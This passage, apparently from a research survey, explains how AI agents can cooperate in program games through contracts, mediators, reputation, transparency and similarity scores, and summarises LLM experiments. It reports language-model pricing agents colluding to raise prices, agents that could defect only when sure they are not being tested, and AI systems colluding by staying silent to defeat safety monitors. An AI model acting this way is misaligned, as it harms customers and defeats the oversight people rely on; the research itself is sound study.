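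Firm A never does worse by delegating than by defecting on its own. If Firm B delegates, Firm A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by defecting. If Firm B acts on its own, Firm A gets the same payoff either way, 0 if Firm B defects and 3 if it cooperates. The mediator gives the firms the same protection as CliqueBot, but they have to agree only on the mediator, not on their agents' code.

According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in equilibria where no group of players can gain by deviating together, a property that Tennenholtz's programs don't guarantee.

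Some mediators can only promise payments. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, that such a mediator can make any equilibrium without randomisation a dominant choice by promising payments it never has to make. In the Stag Hunt, for example, it could promise to compensate anyone who hunts stag alone. Both hunters would then hunt stag, and neither would need compensation. This doesn't help the delivery firms, whose only equilibrium is mutual defection.

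### A public record of past play

The delivery firms will deal with each other only once, but each may later swap records with other firms. Suppose those other firms can see how a firm has behaved and will never cooperate with one that has defected. A firm that defects then gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later deal. If each deal has a one-third chance of being followed by another, the firm will have half a later deal on average, so its expected loss equals its gain. If the chance is higher, the firm does better by cooperating.

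A simple list of defections would also penalise firms that punish defectors. Suppose Firm C defects against Firm B because B cheated Firm A. Firm D sees only that C defected and might punish it too. A better rule is that a firm loses its good standing only if it defects against a partner in good standing. To apply this rule, Firm D needs to know whether C's past partners were in good standing, as well as how C treated them.

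### How language models use these mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared the mechanisms using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the usual two-player game.
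- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers choose prices, and the lower price earns a bonus at the other seller's expense.
- **Public goods game:** three players decide whether to pay into a shared pool.
- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, which decides whether to share the returns.

For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on which to use. In the repeated games, agents saw the last three rounds. In the reputation games, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's past partners.

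The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the agents achieved. Universal defection scores 0% and full cooperation 100%.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
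| Reputation, wider records | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| No mechanism | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated populations in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Populations with contracts, mediation or repetition achieved at least 99% of the gain from full cooperation, while those without a mechanism fell to 2%. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* later ranked similarity scores between first and fourth among these mechanisms, depending on how the scores were calculated.

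In theory, contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation with wider records can all support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, which explains much of the advantage of contracts over mediation. Contracts also carried a risk, since Claude averaged 0.85 points with them in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. Its results varied widely, though.

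Reputation did worst, and more information made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so an agent could do better by starting over under a new name than by earning a good reputation.

The experiment applied every contract automatically and recorded every move correctly, so it tested whether models could design and use these mechanisms, but not whether anyone could enforce them in a real deal.

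### When cooperation harms customers

Outside oversight also matters because agents can cooperate at other people's expense, as pricing agents do when they collude to keep prices high. A program such as FairBot cannot distinguish this collusion from a useful exchange of road records.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether sellers running different models still reach high prices. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds and could not communicate. They ran inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of coordination. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 2.05.

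The table shows the results for some of the markets, averaged over the last 50 rounds of 20 runs. The extra profit is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level.

| Models running the four firms | Share of extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
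| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT firms earned little because they usually charged so much that customers stopped buying. Markets that mixed models averaged 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets averaged 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model looks much more competitive, but the evidence for this is weak after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Customers therefore can't count on sellers' use of different models to keep prices down.

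*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting its rivals now. This is more reassuring than Lee's finding but compatible with it, because Lee's firms ran different models with the same instructions. Differences in agents' goals may disrupt price coordination more reliably than differences in their code.

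*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that Q-learning, a simpler type of learning algorithm, produces high prices only when sellers coordinate their settings. When each seller chooses its settings selfishly, prices are roughly competitive.

Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In California, drivers have filed a proposed class action accusing petrol station operators of using an AI tool to inflate prices, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026), though the accusation is unproven.

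Agents that can talk sometimes agree on prices openly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 in a simulated vending-machine business run by the AI safety company Andon Labs. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to two rival models and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). There was no penalty for breaking the agreement, so GPT-5.6 Sol had little reason to keep it, which in this case benefited customers.

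Supporters of contracts can argue that a written agreement at least gives regulators something to examine. Lee notes that competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, which may not exist when agents arrive at high prices independently. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* suggests requiring firms to show that they tuned their pricing algorithms to maximise their own profits. Two FairBots setting prices might fail a stricter test that requires each agent to take every profitable chance to undercut the other, because they are designed to pass up such chances.

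*Institutional AI* (2026) also found that outside enforcement worked better than instructions. Among language models that could divide markets between themselves, penalties backed by a public log reduced collusion, while a prompt forbidding it did not. But agents can use contracts and mediators to run a cartel just as well as to trade honestly, so someone has to check how they are used.

### What enforcement requires

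Christoffersen and colleagues assume that contracts can't be broken, because the agreed payments happen automatically. In a real deal, someone has to discover that Firm B sent an old record, prove it and collect the fine. Suppose a court detects a fraction *q* of defections and wrongly fines a fraction *r* of honest firms. Defecting then raises a firm's expected fine by (*q* − *r*) times the fine, and this increase has to exceed the 1 that defecting saves. If the court catches half of defectors and wrongly fines a tenth of honest firms, the fine must be above 2.5 to deter defection, though a company with no assets can ignore even a large fine.

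States may have no court that can make them pay for breaking a contract. Software agents may complete many deals before a court hears a complaint about the first. Automatic payments would be faster, but they still require a reliable way to check that the records they depend on are genuine. Contracts are least useful when a breach is hard to observe or the damage is too great for a payment to repair.

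Reputation depends on stable identities. If Firm B can close its account and return under another name, a bad record does it little harm. Refusing to deal with newcomers would prevent this, but would also shut out honest ones. Tewolde and colleagues add that when two agents disagree about what happened between them, everyone who relies on the record has to judge the dispute correctly.

A mediator needs access to both firms' records and could leak them or favour one side. The firms could reduce this risk by using a short, public program as the mediator and inspecting it before they delegate. They would still need to know that the program they inspected is the one that runs, but neither would have to understand the other's agent.

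## How much the agents must see of each other, and whether it can be trusted

The methods described so far range from reading the other agent's complete code to seeing a single similarity score. Full access is rare, so principals need to know how little access is enough and how easily the other side could fake the information it reveals.

### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues model *partial transparency*, in which each program gets some evidence about the other program but does not see the program itself. Both firms choose from the same known list of programs. Firm A's program then receives a belief about Firm B's program, which is a probability for each program on the list. Under full transparency, the belief assigns 100% to the program Firm B submitted. With no transparency, Firm A's program receives the same belief whatever Firm B submits.

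A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. In this model, it works out what it would do against each program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its *caution*. Suppose A's program is DUPOC and assigns a probability of 0.5 to facing another DUPOC, 0.3 to facing TitForTatBot and 0.2 to facing DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. It cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

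DUPOC loses its main guarantee under this rule. Everything it proves about the listed programs is still true, but Firm B may have submitted the one to which DUPOC assigned a low probability.

### Deviations that the other side can't detect

Suppose both firms' programs cooperate, but Firm B can switch to a program that defects and looks the same to Firm A's program. If it switches, A's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so Firm B gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

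Duclaux and colleagues build a theorem on this observation. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its program's action without changing what the other side sees. This must hold for any program it might start from, any belief its program might receive and any action it might want. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise. The proof is short:

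1. Take any equilibrium of the program game and look at the two actions that it produces.
2. Suppose Firm B would earn more by taking a different action against A's action.
3. Firm B can submit a program that takes the better action and looks the same to A's program.
4. A's program then acts as before, so Firm B gains, which can't happen in an equilibrium.
5. So B's action must already be a best response to A's, and the same argument applies to Firm A.

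For the delivery firms, mutual defection is the only remaining equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the players can still both hunt stag, because doing so is an equilibrium even without inspection.

The theorem doesn't depend on how much information the agents have. Even if Firm A knew the supplier, training data and full history of B's agent, that information wouldn't support cooperation if it all stayed the same when Firm B added an instruction to defect. Knowing that both agents run on the same model has this weakness, because Firm B can add the instruction without changing the model. CliqueBot avoids the problem because any change to the other program's text changes the result of its comparison.

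Most real evidence lies between these cases. An imperfect check can still deter defection, so Firm A's evidence doesn't have to expose every deviation, only some.

### What black-box tests miss

A *black-box test* shows what an agent does with chosen inputs, but not how it works. Suppose Firm A puts B's agent through 1,000 practice swaps, and the agent sends the full record every time. An agent that cooperates in exactly those 1,000 cases and defects in all others would produce the same results. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can deviate on every input outside the test set without being detected.

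Tests can deter defection only if the agent can't tell them apart from real requests. Firm A would have to make its practice requests look exactly like real ones, so that B's agent had to treat each request as possibly real. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to *evaluation awareness*, some AI systems' ability to notice that they are being tested. ε-grounded FairBot is vulnerable in the same way when its opponent recognises a simulation.

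### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much the programs had to learn about each other, using their eight-program population and the delivery firms' payoffs. They defined the *transparency level* as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a signal at level 0.5 gives as much information, on average, as one and a half answers.

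The study compared two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, two programs look alike if they take the same action against most of the eight programs. With signals based on code structure, two programs look alike if a few edits would turn one's code into the other's. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code-structure signals |
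|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, both programs defect in every equilibrium at a level of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The jump occurs because each program applies a fixed cut-off to a belief that changes gradually. Just below the threshold, that belief falls slightly short of the cut-off, so programs that would cooperate if they recognised each other defect instead.

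Caution protects a program from defectors but makes cooperation harder. A program with a caution of 1 needs certainty, so cooperation requires full transparency. Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended there once full cooperation was possible. Below the level of transparency needed for full cooperation, populations ended in mutual defection except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled among several programs and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time.

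The exact numbers apply only to this list of programs and depend on the assumption that short proofs of a failed search don't exist. If such proofs do exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold, and cautious programs can also cooperate in some separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency helps in general, since a program that learns more may also act differently.

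Some researchers want to prevent cooperation between AI agents. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misconduct, and the two systems can collude by both staying silent. A designer could try to let the systems learn less about each other than they need to collude, but nobody has measured how much that is for large neural networks.

### Whether behaviour is the better thing to check

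Several of the methods described earlier judge a program by its behaviour, because equivalent programs can have very different code. In the table, neither behavioural nor code-structure signals are better at every level of caution. Code-structure signals need half as much transparency as behavioural ones at a caution of 0.5 and also need less at 0.6 and 0.7, but they need more at 0.8 and 0.9.

The behavioural signal in this experiment is also broader than Firm A needs, because it compares how programs act against all eight opponents, while Firm A cares only about how B's program will act against its own. DUPOC and OBot, for example, take the same action against six of the eight programs, but DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC and OBot defects against it. If Firm A has submitted DUPOC and the signal confuses these two programs, Firm A can't tell whether B's program will cooperate. Code structure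 can mislead too, since CooperateBot and DefectBot differ by a single word but act differently against every opponent.

The experiment shows that code can be useful evidence even when two programs' code isn't identical. It doesn't show whether similar code or similar behaviour is harder to fake, because none of the programs disguised itself. Firm B could rewrite a defector so that its code resembled DUPOC's. It could also make the defector behave like DUPOC against everyone except Firm A's program. Cooperation in the real deal is the only thing Firm B can't fake without giving up the gain from defecting, but Firm A can't observe it in advance. Firm A can try to predict it by proof or simulation, and a general comparison of past behaviour is a weaker substitute.

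### How language models respond to a similarity score

A similarity score gives an agent even less information, but many language models act on one. For *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models how similar another agent's decision-making was to theirs, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and collected ten answers from each model at each step. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent had the same information.

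In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, the researchers' theory of similarity predicts that players will switch from defecting to cooperating at a score of 50%.

Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, which matches what Tewolde and colleagues found. With a score, the models differed widely:

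- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose largely at random, though it cooperated slightly more often as the score rose.

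The models' written reasoning suggests why. Nearly all the models tried to maximise their own payoff and seldom mentioned the total. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that the other agent would copy its choice 40% of the time and otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting was worth 1, so it defected. At 100%, GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection was dominant and that an identical reasoner would see this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 used both kinds of argument, but at 100% it used GPT-5.4 mini's, which may explain why its cooperation collapsed.

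Most of the models also responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made little difference. When the researchers raised the value of the other player's cooperation, so that mutual cooperation paid 5 or 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. The theory predicts a switch to cooperation at 20% when mutual cooperation pays 5, and at 10% when it pays 10. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's switch became sharper and moved closer to the predicted 50%.

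Rewording the same score changed some models' choices. When the researchers presented the score as a difference, so that 80% similar became 20% different, Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed. DeepSeek cooperated a little less, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some cases when told only that a score existed but wasn't available.

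The researchers then tested five of the models, Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma, in four other games:

- **Public goods game:** With three players, only Gemini cooperated often. DeepSeek and Gemma never did so more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Gemini still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek did too, except that it mostly defected at 100%. Gemma cooperated only at 100%, and then about 60% of the time.
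- **Stag Hunt:** The models usually hunted stag without a score, so the main effect was that low scores made them choose the safer hare.
- **Chicken:** Most models swerved about 90% of the time without a score and more often with one. But at 0%, Gemma always went straight, since a driver who was completely different could be expected to swerve.

Gemma's answer in Chicken shows that a false score can be dangerous even if it is low. Two copies of Gemma that each received a score of 0% would both go straight and crash.

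### Scores that mean nothing

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues next told the same five models where the score came from. The sources included a personality test, moral dilemmas, questions about decision theory and a test of how agents responded to similarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two other sources were noise. In one, an outside process tossed a coin many times for each agent, regardless of what the agent wrote, and counted how often the two sequences matched. The prompt explained all this and added that random sequences would match about 49% of the time.

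Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded the random scores, and when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to any others. The researchers compare the effect of random scores to people being more willing to help a stranger who shares their birthday. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score was, so its choices don't show whether it detected that the scores were random.

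The models also barely distinguished between the meaningful sources, although they were prompted to think hard about how relevant each one was. A firm dealing with Gemini or Claude might therefore get cooperation just by supplying a high number. The number wouldn't change if the firm switched to an agent that defects, so the theorem about undetectable deviations applies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues warn against using signals that nobody can verify.

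### Scores measured between real models

They also measured how similar the five models really were, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. Two of these were TRAIT, a personality test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The other two covered moral dilemmas and decision theory. They calculated one similarity score from how often two models gave the same answer. For the other score, a model read its partner's answers, explanations or both and judged how similar they were to its own way of thinking, without seeing its own answers.

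The scores fell between 62% and 99%, except those for matching answers on Humanity's Last Exam, which were much lower. Chance can account for part of a high score. Random answers to the moral dilemmas would match 49.4% of the time, so a score of 80% there is only about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. The table shows how much of the possible gain they achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

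| Source of the score | Matching answers | Judged from answers and explanations | Judged from answers only | Judged from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| Personality (TRAIT) | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

These are large improvements on the near-universal defection without a score, but they depend heavily on the scoring method, as the row for Humanity's Last Exam shows. The same models in the same game achieved 2% of the gain with one score and 62% with another, so at least one of those scores must be a poor guide to how alike the models are in this decision.

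The averages also include exploitation. When one player cooperates and the other defects, their payoffs of 0 and 3 average 1.5, which counts as half of the possible gain. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every similarity score, yet its measured similarity to the other models was as high as theirs to one another. A model that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of this score will receive a payoff of 0.

### Shared identity or shared reasoning

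An agent may receive the other agent's name instead of a number. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 play a 20-round public goods game. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The player gave up each point it contributed, and both players then received 0.8 points. Each model was told that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. The second statement was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o always played Claude and Llama always played Qwen3.

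In the first study, the false name changed average contributions by up to about 4 points a round. The effect was largest when models were told to maximise their own payoff. Under that instruction, Claude contributed between 3.0 and 3.9 points more when told it faced itself, and Qwen3 between 2.6 and 4.2 more. When the instruction was to prioritise the common good, being told they faced themselves made GPT-4o contribute about 2 points less and Qwen3 between 2.3 and 3.4 less. Every model except Llama showed a gap of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before there were any past moves to react to.

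For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's name in every round. The effect on the self-interested Claude's contributions then shrank to about half a point at most. In the third study, four real copies of each model played together. Qwen3 with cooperative instructions contributed more in the early rounds when it knew it faced copies of itself, the reverse of its response in the first study. A shared name can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on the instructions and the setting.

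A name may matter mainly because of what it implies about the other agent's decisions. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of shared identity from that of shared reasoning in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when either one's decisions matched theirs, so shared reasoning produced the effect and shared identity added nothing. Model families still differed considerably. For the delivery firms, this suggests that a common supplier is useful to an agent only as evidence that the other agent will decide the same way.

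Agents can also look for that evidence in past behaviour. In the 2026 experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, language models inferred similarity from complete records of play. Some records covered the agents' earlier games with each other, while others showed how each had played separately against the same computer-controlled characters. The second kind would suit two firms that have never met. A record is harder to invent than a number, and an agent can judge which parts are relevant. But it is still black-box evidence, so an agent could play well against the characters and then defect against a real partner.

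### What would make a score trustworthy

A useful score has to measure how much more likely B's agent is to cooperate when A's agent cooperates than when it defects. For the delivery firms, that difference has to exceed one third for cooperation to be worthwhile. Two agents can agree often even when the difference is zero. If each independently defects in 95% of its tests, they will make the same choice about 90% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, but B's agent will cooperate 5% of the time whatever A's agent does.

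Firm A should also want tests with the same payoffs, language and instructions as the real deal. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues didn't calculate the real models' scores from the most relevant source on their list, which recorded how agents responded to similarity scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even results from the right game may not carry over to a deal with different stakes. *More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one, but with larger payoffs Claude and Gemini did the opposite.

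A third party should produce the score by testing the exact version of each agent that will take part. This matters more when one model judges another's explanations. In the experiments, the judges didn't know that their ratings would affect a later game. In a real deal, Firm B could train its agent to write explanations that resemble those of Firm A's agent, without changing how its own agent behaves.

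The most direct way to check the score is to plant defectors. A tester could take an agent that normally cooperates, add an instruction to defect in the actual deal and recalculate its score. Suppose A's agent cooperates with any agent whose score passes a threshold. The score then deters defection as long as the pass rate for cooperative agents is more than 33 percentage points higher than the rate for planted defectors. Pass rates of 90% for cooperative agents and 50% for defectors would be enough, but 90% and 60% would not.

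Some of the planted agents should defect only when they are confident that they aren't in a test. If they still score as high as honest agents, the score doesn't protect the firm from them. Firm A would then need to inspect the agent's code, make the tests indistinguishable from the deal, or rely on a contract that penalises a useless record after delivery.

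## Games with unequal payoffs: which deal to cooperate on

Even a score that no defector could fake would tell Firm A only that B's agent is willing to cooperate. That is enough in the original deal, where the records are equally valuable and full cooperation gives each firm 2. Now suppose B's record covers roads that A's drivers seldom use, so it is worth only 1.5 to Firm A. A's record is still worth 3 to Firm B, and giving up a record still costs either firm 1. The payoffs become:

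| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent cooperates** | 0.5, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A's agent defects** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defection is still dominant, and both firms still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But Firm B now gets four times as much from mutual cooperation as Firm A does, so Firm A may want better terms. If B's agent always cooperates and A's cooperates with probability *p*, Firm A gets 1.5 − *p* and Firm B gets 3*p* − 1. Neither firm loses by such a deal as long as *p* is at least one third. The firms can therefore cooperate on many different deals, but they disagree about which is best, because a higher *p* helps Firm B and hurts Firm A.

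### Four standards of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists four well-known standards for choosing among such deals. The table applies them to the firms, assuming that both firms defect if they fail to agree.

| Standard | *p* | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
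| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Nash | about 0.917 | 0.58 | 1.75 | 2.33 |
| Greatest total | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky standard gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Firm A could hope for about 1.17, which it gets when *p* is one third and Firm B gains nothing. Firm B could hope for about 2.33, which it gets if A's agent always cooperates and B's agent cooperates two thirds of the time. The fractions are equal at *p* = 0.8, where each firm gets 60% of the most it could hope for. The Nash standard maximises the product of the two gains.

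In the original symmetric game, all four standards recommend full cooperation. Stastny and colleagues point out that in any symmetric game where the players can randomise together, all *impartial* standards (those that ignore which player is which) recommend the same outcome.

Each standard also has a weakness. Equal gains and the greatest total both require a common scale for the two firms' payoffs. If Firm A counted in units half as large, all its payoffs would double, and equal gains would require a *p* of 0.8 instead of 0.625. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards would still recommend the same deals. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal depends on options that nobody takes. If a regulator banned every deal with *p* below one half, the most Firm A could get would fall to 1, and its payoff under this standard from 0.7 to about 0.66. Under the Nash standard, a change that makes some outcomes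 more valuable can leave one player worse off.

### Two cooperative agents that get nothing

Suppose Firm A considers equal gains fair and Firm B prefers the greatest total gain. Each submits a program that plays its part in its firm's preferred deal if the other program will play the other part, and otherwise defects. B's program finds that A's will cooperate at most 62.5% of the time, which is less than B's deal requires, so it defects. A's program finds that B's won't play its part in A's deal, so it defects too. Both firms get 0, although any of the four deals would have given Firm A at least 0.5 and Firm B at least 0.875.

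Neither program deceived the other or misread its code, so better inspection wouldn't help. The result isn't a program equilibrium, since either firm would gain by accepting the other's terms, but it can still happen if each firm expects the other to give way. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, model such cases with *subjective equilibrium*, in which each principal's program is best given that principal's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. They note that earlier work on program games had concentrated on equilibria rather than failures to reach one.

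### What the existing methods select

The folk theorems for identical programs and for difference scores allow all four deals. But each deal needs its own program text or its own difference function, so someone has to choose the deal first. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) treats this as a general limit of folk theorems. To agree on one deal, the players may first have to agree on what would happen without it, and each has a reason to claim it expects to get its own way.

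Among programs that use proof or simulation, two DUPOCs still cooperate fully, and so do two ε-grounded FairBots, though ε must now be below one third to give Firm A a reason to cooperate. They settle on the greatest-total deal only because the designers labelled "always send the full record" as cooperation, which is a poor reason to choose it. If the designers had defined cooperation for A's agent as sending the record 62.5% of the time, the same programs would have settled on equal gains.

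With similarity scores, unequal payoffs can stop full cooperation from being an equilibrium. In the threshold example, where both firms choose a threshold of 1, lowering Firm A's threshold by *x* makes A's agent cooperate 2*x* less often and B's agent *x* less often. With the new payoffs, Firm A saves 2*x* and loses only 1.5*x*, so it benefits from lowering its threshold. The theorem that gives both principals equal payoffs doesn't apply, because it assumes a symmetric game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* leaves open whether a more general version exists, and notes that similarity is especially hard to define when the players' roles differ. In the equal-gains deal, for instance, the two agents are supposed to act differently.

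*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* likewise defines its similarity equilibrium only for symmetric games. By the reasoning behind it, cooperation is worthwhile for firm B's agent if the chance that the other agent will follow its choice is above one third, but for firm A's agent only if that chance is above two thirds. If the chance is one half, the same reasoning leads B's agent to cooperate and A's to defect.

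### Working down a list of deals

A program that searches for proofs could have an order of targets. It would look for a proof that both sides will accept its favourite deal, then try the next one if it finds none. Critch and colleagues posed a simple version of this as an open problem. They added a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting:

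| | Cooperate | Defect | Encroach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Encroach** | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The proposed program, CDEBot, cooperates if it can prove that both sides will cooperate. Failing that, it defects if it can prove that both will defect, and otherwise it encroaches. It should reach mutual cooperation with DUPOC and mutual defection with EUPOD, which encroaches unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

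Moving from the first target to the second is the difficult step. CDEBot defects only after its search for mutual cooperation has failed, so a proof of mutual defection has to account for that failure. Critch and colleagues couldn't see how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem here.

CDEBot's problem is also easier than the delivery firms'. Both players in the three-action game prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to mutual encroachment, so they can work down the same list of outcomes. Firm A's list would start at *p* = 0.625 and go up, while Firm B's would start at *p* = 1 and go down. Even if the lists contained the same deals, each firm would want the other to compromise first.

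### Trading places

Agents in different roles could check how each would act in the other's position. To allow this, each firm would submit a program with instructions for both roles, as in Tennenholtz's construction. The check would expose a program that favoured whichever side it was on, such as one that demanded *p* = 1/3 when acting for Firm A and *p* = 1 when acting for Firm B.

The check wouldn't settle whether programs should aim for equal gains or the greatest total. A program that aims for equal gains would accept 0.875 in either role, while one that aims for the greatest total would accept 0.5 as Firm A and 2 as Firm B. Both programs are impartial, but they would still defect against each other.

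The firms would have more reason to agree if they chose their programs before a coin toss assigned the roles. With a shared standard, each firm would expect ½(1.5 − *p*) + ½(3*p* − 1), or 0.25 + *p*. This equals 0.875 if the standard is equal gains and 1.25 if it is the greatest total, so both firms would prefer the greatest total. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi defended maximising total welfare with a similar argument. The game with the coin toss is also symmetric, and its payoffs are additively separable, so it meets the uniqueness theorem's conditions on the game.

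But the firms already know their roles. Firm A would have agreed to accept 0.5 before a coin toss, but the toss never took place, so this gives it no selfish reason to accept 0.5 now. It also loses nothing by promising to be generous in Firm B's role, since it will never have to act in that role. Comparing roles therefore helps principals who want to be impartial or who will deal with each other in both roles, but it gives little protection in a single deal with fixed roles.

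### Learned agents with different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested whether agents that learn to cooperate run into the same disagreement. One of their games was an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the highest total, Stravinsky is better for the player who gets less, and tossing a coin between the two satisfies the Nash standard.

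Another experiment used a modified Coin Game in which two players could collect some coins only by moving onto them together. Always collecting these coins together gave the greatest total payoff but benefited one player more. Under a more equal standard, the player who benefited less could sometimes take one of the other coins alone without being punished.

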